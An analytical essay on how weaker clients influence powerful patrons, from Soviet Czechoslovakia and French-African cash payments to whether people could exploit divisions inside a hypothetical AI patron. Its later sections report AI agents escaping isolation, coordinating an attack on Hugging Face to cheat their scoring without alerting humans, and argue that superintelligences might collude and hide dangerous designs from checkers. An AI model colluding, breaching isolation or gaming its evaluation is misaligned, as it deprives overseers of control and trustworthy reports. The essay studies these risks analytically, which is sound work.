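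Ján Koscelanský, the party secretary in eastern Slovakia, was one of the sources for these reports. He regularly met his counterpart across the border. He supported Dubček at first and tried to reassure the Ukrainians, but in May he remarked that the Slovaks might one day have to liberate the Czech lands again, with Soviet help. Shelest passed this on to the Politburo. A minor official in the client state had supplied evidence for a policy he mostly opposed, and he had no way to correct the impression in Moscow.

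### France and its African clients

France is harder to classify because it has free elections and a parliament, but for decades its presidents ran policy toward the former African colonies from their own office, with little interference. In 1960 Charles de Gaulle gave the job to Jacques Foccart, who built a network of personal ties with African rulers. Critics later called the system *Françafrique*. French troops protected friendly rulers, and French companies got oil and uranium. Omar Bongo, who ruled oil-rich Gabon from 1967 to 2009, owed his presidency to Foccart.

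Stephen Smith's *Nodding and Winking* (2010), an essay on the French retreat from Africa, describes two sets of presidential advisers under Nicolas Sarkozy, who took office in 2007. Diplomats handled official business, while the chief of staff, Claude Guéant, received visitors introduced by the lawyer Robert Bourgi. Bourgi, who was born in Senegal to a Lebanese family and had worked for Foccart, called Bongo "papa".

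#### Cash for both sides

Bourgi has said since 2011 that he helped African presidents give money to French politicians, and he published a memoir about it in 2024. BBC's *France's Mr Africa spills the beans on secret cash* summarizes his account. When an election approached, he took a message to African capitals for Jacques Chirac, the conservative leader, and envoys later brought cash to his Paris office. He puts the total at about $10 million for each of the presidential elections Chirac won, in 1995 and 2002. He says one delivery from Burkina Faso arrived in small notes hidden in drums.

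By this account, Bongo paid rival parties. Bourgi says he went to Libreville, Gabon's capital, in January 1988 to collect money for Chirac and met Roland Dumas in the waiting room. Dumas was a close ally of the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, whom Chirac was about to challenge. Dumas went in first and said as he came out that there was "still a bit left".

Paying both sides would have made good sense for Bongo. The winner of the election would decide almost alone whether French troops protected Bongo, and he could not know in advance who would win. By paying each candidate, he could buy a friendship with whoever won.

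Chirac and his former chief of staff, Dominique de Villepin, strongly denied Bourgi's claims, as did officials in Burkina Faso. A former presidential adviser in Ivory Coast conceded that such gifts were "historical practice". French investigators opened a preliminary inquiry and dropped it because the payments were too old. Africa Confidential's *Françafrique's high priest gives up his secrets* (2024) notes that most of the memoir's stories can't be checked and flatter their author.

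Foccart's diary is further evidence of the practice, though not of Bourgi's particular stories. In February 1973, before a close parliamentary election, Foccart recorded that Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the president of Ivory Coast, had sent him a large sum for the campaign, and not for the first time. Foccart planned to keep part of it and return the rest. He wrote this down at the time and had little reason to invent it in his own diary.

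#### The list and the minister

The memoir also reproduces Bongo's handwritten list of the people he wanted Chirac to appoint to particular cabinet posts. Because it is a document, the list is stronger evidence than an anecdote. It shows that Bongo felt entitled to advise on the French government, but not that Chirac took any of his advice.

Jean-Marie Bockel's case is better documented. In January 2008, as Sarkozy's junior minister for relations with Africa, he publicly attacked *Françafrique* and African rulers' waste of public money. Bongo publicly demanded his dismissal. In March Sarkozy moved him to a junior post dealing with war veterans. Bockel's successor visited Bongo soon afterwards with Guéant and Bourgi, as if to be introduced.

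The demand and the result were public, but Sarkozy's reason is less clear. Smith asks whether Sarkozy was appeasing an important ally or returning a favour for campaign money, and leaves the question open. The move was also part of a wider reshuffle after local elections, and a president might well want to replace a minister who had embarrassed him, regardless of who complained. But Bockel had been repeating Sarkozy's own 2006 call for an end to informal emissaries and secret dealings, which makes it harder to believe that Bockel's views were the only problem.

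The debt owed by Gabon and Congo-Brazzaville shows how quickly such a president could act. Their rulers had asked Chirac to cancel 30% of it, and he offered 5%. Sarkozy cancelled 20% in his first weeks in office, over his finance ministry's objections. If Paul and Paul are right about how many votes a change needs in Washington, no American client could have won such a concession so quickly.

IPS's *FRANCE*, a 2009 news report, describes a book by the investigative journalist Pierre Péan, who wrote that Bongo and the president of Congo-Brazzaville, Denis Sassou Nguesso, had complained about Bockel to Bernard Kouchner, Sarkozy's foreign minister. Péan also wrote that their governments had paid €4.6 million to two consulting firms linked to Kouchner for advice on health care. IPS had copies of documents showing that Gabon settled its last bills in early 2008, after Kouchner had become a minister.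 The consulting was legal. Kouchner denied any wrongdoing, called the accusations grotesque and said he was suing Péan for defamation. The report does not connect the payments to Bockel's removal.

| Claim | Main witness | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast's president sent money for the 1973 election | Foccart, who received it | Written down at the time |
| Dumas and Bourgi both collected from Bongo in 1988 | Bourgi alone | None; Bongo and Dumas had both died before the memoir appeared |
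| African rulers gave Chirac about $10 million in both 1995 and 2002 | Bourgi alone for the amounts | Chirac denied it; his old rival Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said Bongo had paid for at least one Chirac campaign |
| Bongo listed the French ministers he wanted | The list itself, in Bourgi's memoir | No sign that Chirac followed it |
| Bongo demanded Bockel's removal | Bongo, in public | Sarkozy moved Bockel in March 2008; his motive is unknown |
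| Bongo and Sassou Nguesso complained to Kouchner about Bockel | Péan alone | None |

#### When the president stopped listening

Even a well-connected African ruler could fail to get French help. In 1996 Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, was losing a war against rebels and asked France for 1,000 special forces troops. According to Bourgi, Foccart pleaded for him, but Chirac passed the request to his prime minister, Alain Juppé, who refused. Mobutu fell the next year. France was therefore less centralized than the system's critics implied, at least when Chirac did not want to insist.

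The personal ties did not pass easily from one generation to the next. Reuters' *French policy shift leaves Gabon president Bongo out in the cold* describes the aftermath of the disputed 2016 election, in which Bongo's son Ali claimed a second term. French troops had helped put down protests against his father in 1990, but President François Hollande, who had declared *Françafrique* over, would not endorse the 2016 result. By then French companies and the French public also cared much less about the region, so it is hard to say how much of the change was Hollande's own choice. In 2023 Gabon's army overthrew Ali Bongo, and France did not rescue him.

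### What a client can still do under one ruler

Voters, legislators and newspapers did little for clients whose patron had a single ruler. Augustus's Senate still met, but the favours that Josephus records came from Augustus and Agrippa. Soviet newspapers printed what the Politburo had approved. Unlike the diasporas that lobby in Washington, western Ukrainians could not vote their leaders out, but they had ties across the border, and their unrest worried Shelest enough that he demanded an invasion.

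An agency was useful mainly as a way of reaching the ruler. Roman governors in Syria approved Herod's campaign in Nabataea, but this did not protect him when Augustus lost his temper. KGB officers could carry a letter to Brezhnev, but the KGB's opinion mattered because Andropov held a position near the top.

Personal favour remained and became more valuable. Information also became more valuable, because a ruler whose subordinates compete to please him has trouble checking what he hears. Evangelista's later book, *Unarmed Forces*, found that foreign scientists could influence Soviet policy because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. The same opening helped Syllaeus and the Czechoslovak hardliners, who supplied false information. American intelligence analysts tested Netanyahu's predictions about Iran overnight in 2026, whereas Augustus did not learn that Syllaeus had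 lied until Nicolaus gained an audience.

Clients also still paid by giving gifts to the ruler and the people around him. This is well attested for Herod and likely for several African presidents. There is no sign of it in the Soviet case, where a client earned favour by showing loyalty and following Moscow's idea of socialism.

The institutional view explains these differences well, but it does little to predict which client the ruler will favour. Brezhnev and Gorbachev led much the same system, but Brezhnev ignored the foreign scientists and Gorbachev adopted their ideas. Kádár and Ulbricht took part in the same talks in 1968, and the Soviet leaders took Ulbricht's side. Explaining that choice requires looking at what the Soviet leaders believed and feared, which is the subject of the view that the patron's own interests decide.

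Clients of a single ruler lose the most when they want to stop something, because they have no one else to appeal to. Dubček needed only to prevent the decision to invade. In Washington he might have found a senator to delay it, a committee to hold hearings or a newspaper to question the need for troops. In Moscow only the leaders who had lost patience with him could have stopped the invasion.

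## Whether an AI patron would have divisions that people could use

Dubček had nobody to appeal to in Moscow once the Politburo had lost patience with him. People could face the same problem if they came to depend on powerful AI systems that did not share their aims. Such an AI patron is still hypothetical, because companies train today's AI models, decide what they may do and can switch them off. Any account of its internal politics therefore rests mostly on analogy, with a little evidence from recent experiments and one large security incident.

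An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust during training. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Engineers call a copy an agent when it works through a task with some independence.

### What the five channels rely on

A diaspora lobby works because some of the patron's citizens have relatives in the client state and can vote. AI systems have no human relatives. The nearest equivalent might be an attachment to people that forms in training, because models learn from human writing and companies train them to help people. If that attachment were strong in all of the patron's agents, the patron would share people's aims and people would not need a lobby. A lobby could work only if the attachment were strong in some agents and weak in others, and if the attached agents had some power over the rest.

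Senators listened to Greek Americans partly because voters could remove senators from office. A group of AI agents might settle questions by voting, but no outsider could threaten an agent with defeat at the next election. People might have written a right of approval into the system before they came to depend on it. They would use that right openly, as a client uses a treaty, and it would protect them only as long as the patron respected it.

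Divisions between agencies look more promising. American generals argued for Spain because they wanted its bases. AI agents can also have separate tasks, different permissions and limited budgets of computing time. An agent running a port might need the dockers' cooperation and argue for them against an agent assigned to cut costs. People could use such a division much as Spain did. But the armed forces want bases year after year and promote officers who agree, while an agent's interest in the port could end with its assignment. Whoever hands out the assignments could also change the agent's instructions, which is more control than a president has over his cabinet in Krasner's account.

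A campaign aimed at the patron's public works only if the rulers have to worry about what that public thinks. An AI patron would care about human opinion only if it needed human labour or consent, and withholding those is bargaining from outside, not influence within the patron's politics. People might influence later models through what they write, because models learn from text, but the patron could choose which text its successors learned from.

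Computing power is a rough equivalent of money. People who controlled the chips and electricity could offer an agent more running time, as Bongo offered French politicians cash. But people with that much control would hardly be clients, because they could turn the machines off.

Clients of a single ruler could still gain influence through personal favour, gifts and information. If an AI patron knew more than its clients did, their information would be much less useful to it. Risse observed that a closed state is hard to enter but easy to influence from within. Getting inside would then help clients little, since few people would have anything new to tell the patron.

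### The case for unity

Agents in different roles within an AI patron may be copies of the same model, whereas government departments employ people with different educations and friends. An argument that fails with one copy will probably fail with the others. Suppose a client has a 1% chance of winning over each of 100 officials. Its chance of winning over at least one is 63% if they decide independently, but still 1% if they are copies that always respond alike. Copies with different instructions do respond differently, so the chance with real agents would fall somewhere in between.

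The best-known argument that AI systems would unite even if they had different aims comes from *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that very capable AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences, systems far more capable than any person, that all want different things. He expects them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people could not reason reliably about the systems' code and so could not take part in the bargains.

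Yudkowsky also considers a plan to set one AI against another. People ask one system to design advanced machinery and a second to check the design. Unknown to them, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants paperclips. People hope that the checker will report a dangerous design, since it gains nothing from staples. But the designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify the commitment by reading the designer's code, it does better by staying quiet.

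This argument depends on how far the two systems can trust each other. Suppose two equally strong systems are dividing 100 units of resources. If they settle, each gets 50. If they fight, the fighting destroys 30 units and the winner takes the other 70. People offer to help one of them in return for 5 units if it wins, and their help raises its chance of winning to 60%. Fighting would then give that system an expected 39 units, which is 60% of the 65 left after the people's share. If a broken settlement would leave it with nothing, it should settle only when it is more than 78% sure that its rival will keep the agreement. Below that, it does better to fight with people's help. Yudkowsky in effect claims that sufficiently capable systems could be almost certain that their rivals would keep an agreement.

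Factions in a state can rarely be held to their promises, as Israel's supporters in the Senate learned when Carter decided to break his promise about arms for Saudi Arabia. A faction that doesn't trust its rivals to keep their word has reason to look for outside help, which a client can offer.

Yudkowsky says his example excludes human-level intelligences, which could not check each other's commitments in this way. He adds a version that needs less theory, in which the designer hides in its design a new AI that would visibly divide everything between the two systems. But this version still requires a checker with superhuman abilities. Both versions are thought experiments, and the essay includes no test of them.

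### The case for division

Several companies train powerful AI models in different ways, so people might depend on several systems with different aims. They could then threaten to change sides, as some clients did during the Cold War. This would be bargaining among separate patrons, whereas leverage inside a patron requires a division within one system or within a group that acts together. Rivalry between patrons also does not always help the weak. The rival European powers that met in Berlin in 1884 agreed on rules for claiming African territory without including any African ruler.

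Even similar AI systems may be divided. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expects many AIs with unintended goals either to care mainly about themselves or to be quite unsure what they would value after thinking it over. Two copies that each want to survive may have opposed interests even though their goals are of the same kind. An AI that is unsure of its own eventual values has reason to doubt that other AIs will end up sharing them.

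A reader disputed this last step in a reply to Redwood Research, arguing that an AI could be unsure what it would come to value and still believe that other AIs with unintended goals would reach similar conclusions, just as some people believe that human values would converge. The reader did not address the point about self-interest.

Some systems might also partly share human aims while others did not. This possibility most resembles a diaspora, because the systems that shared those aims would help without people having to outbid anyone. But people would have to know which systems these were, and Yudkowsky warns that a capable AI can choose its visible behaviour to deceive. Even the Nationalist Chinese embassy, which was dealing with human lobbyists, had trouble knowing what its agents in Washington had achieved.

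### What groups of agents have done so far

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given a very large number of agents separate computer-security tasks and had meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to leave messages for the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

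Agents started and stopped at different times, so the difference between 1,200 and 700 does not mean that 500 agents were opposed. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

Some agents dissented. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group for consent to e-mail a researcher and request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it, regarding the e-mail as a way of manipulating a real person. One objector could therefore block an action, much as a senator can place a hold on an arms sale. But no human had lobbied the objector, and it had probably taken part in the attack itself.

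An agent that warned people would have been more useful to them. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none did would have been less than one in 100,000. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered alerting humans, but none that had tried. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. The search relied on an AI model that made mistakes, so it may have missed a case. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that the agents did not decide independently. About 95% of them were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model.

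The closest thing to kinship in the incident was between agents, which often called each other peers. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. This is only partial evidence against the idea that copies will put themselves first, because volunteers often believed they had already spoiled their chances or had little computing time left, and when one tried to delay, another pressed it to keep its promise.

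The agents also had trouble trusting each other. They quarrelled over shared files, and after one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to publish keys for signing their messages. A signature can prove who wrote a message, but Yudkowsky's bargains require proof that the writer will keep a promise. The agents achieved most of their cooperation without that proof.

These agents did not form political factions. Members of a faction want something that their rivals do not, and they stay together long enough to compete for control. The agents had separate tasks but a common goal, and most of the activity METR examined took place within five days. Because they shared a goal, their cooperation is weak evidence that systems with opposed aims would unite.

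*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), published that November, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same jobs. The teams had no reason to break any rules. One job was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept costs low, but no program could do both.

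With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. When the task was to build a program that recommended news articles, the same model's teams did only about 3 points worse on safety. The gap therefore depended heavily on the task, and more capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

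In the sepsis job, the teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent kept to its own part and left the safety of the whole to the others. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

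Such a team would give people many agents to approach but little reason to expect help from any of them. Divided authority in wartime Washington helped T. V. Soong because the departments had their own reasons to agree to his requests. The agents in these teams all ran on one model and worked toward the same goal, so they had no such reasons, and the experiment could not have produced factions. It also tested only Anthropic's models.

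Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably improve the teams' results. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. By analogy, people who depended on an AI system might get more from one office with a duty to protect them than from many agents they could lobby. But the people who wanted safety in the experiment also designed the team, whereas clients of an AI patron would have to persuade the patron to create the office.

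Agents may find it harder to cooperate when they do have different goals. According to Anthropic, today's agents can work together efficiently in some arrangements, but they stumble when they must treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. That arrangement is closer to politics than either case above. An outsider might exploit the resulting confusion, but perhaps only for a while, because Anthropic considers it crucial that agents learn to coordinate.

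### People as the divided side

Keohane and Nye argued that a weaker state could make up for its weakness by being more coherent than its stronger partner. With an AI patron, the stronger side might also be more coherent. People belong to rival states, companies and parties, so an AI system that wanted something from them could work through all five channels in every capital at once. Moscow was in a similar position in 1968, when it found five of Dubček's colleagues who would sign a letter.

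This is also an analogy, but there is direct evidence about one part of it, AI's ability to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

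Coaching did little to help the debaters. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and at the same speed. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI apparently won by supplying more information faster. People might limit a chatbot in this way, but an AI patron would have little reason to accept the limit.

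How many people an AI system can reach probably matters even more. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of humans. Suppose 60% of voters oppose a measure. A human campaign that talks to one opponent in 20 and wins over 34% of them raises support from 40% to 41%. An AI system that talks to half the opponents and wins over 48% of them raises it to about 54%. Real campaigns would do worse, because people in an experiment have agreed to listen and Hackenburg and colleagues recorded their opinions immediately afterwards.

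The experiments tested persuasion on ordinary members of the public, not on legislators or officials, who hear from persuaders every day. The AI systems argued for positions that researchers had assigned them, so the results do not show that any system would try to persuade people on its own behalf. If rival systems argued on opposite sides, much of the effect could cancel out. The advantage is greatest if the AI systems are united, but the evidence is weakest on whether they would be.

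Yudkowsky expects persuasion to go much further, because he thinks human operators "are not secure systems". He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and still cannot tell why the air comes out cold. He argues that a superintelligence could manipulate people in ways they would not understand even if they watched it happen. The experiments do not support a claim that strong, because the AI in them won by giving people more information, a method anyone can recognize.

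People would also need help to find out what was happening inside the patron. The Nawab of Arcot relied on Benfield for his letters in English, and Wijk and colleagues were in a milder version of his position. They had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the incident. These readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have detected any.
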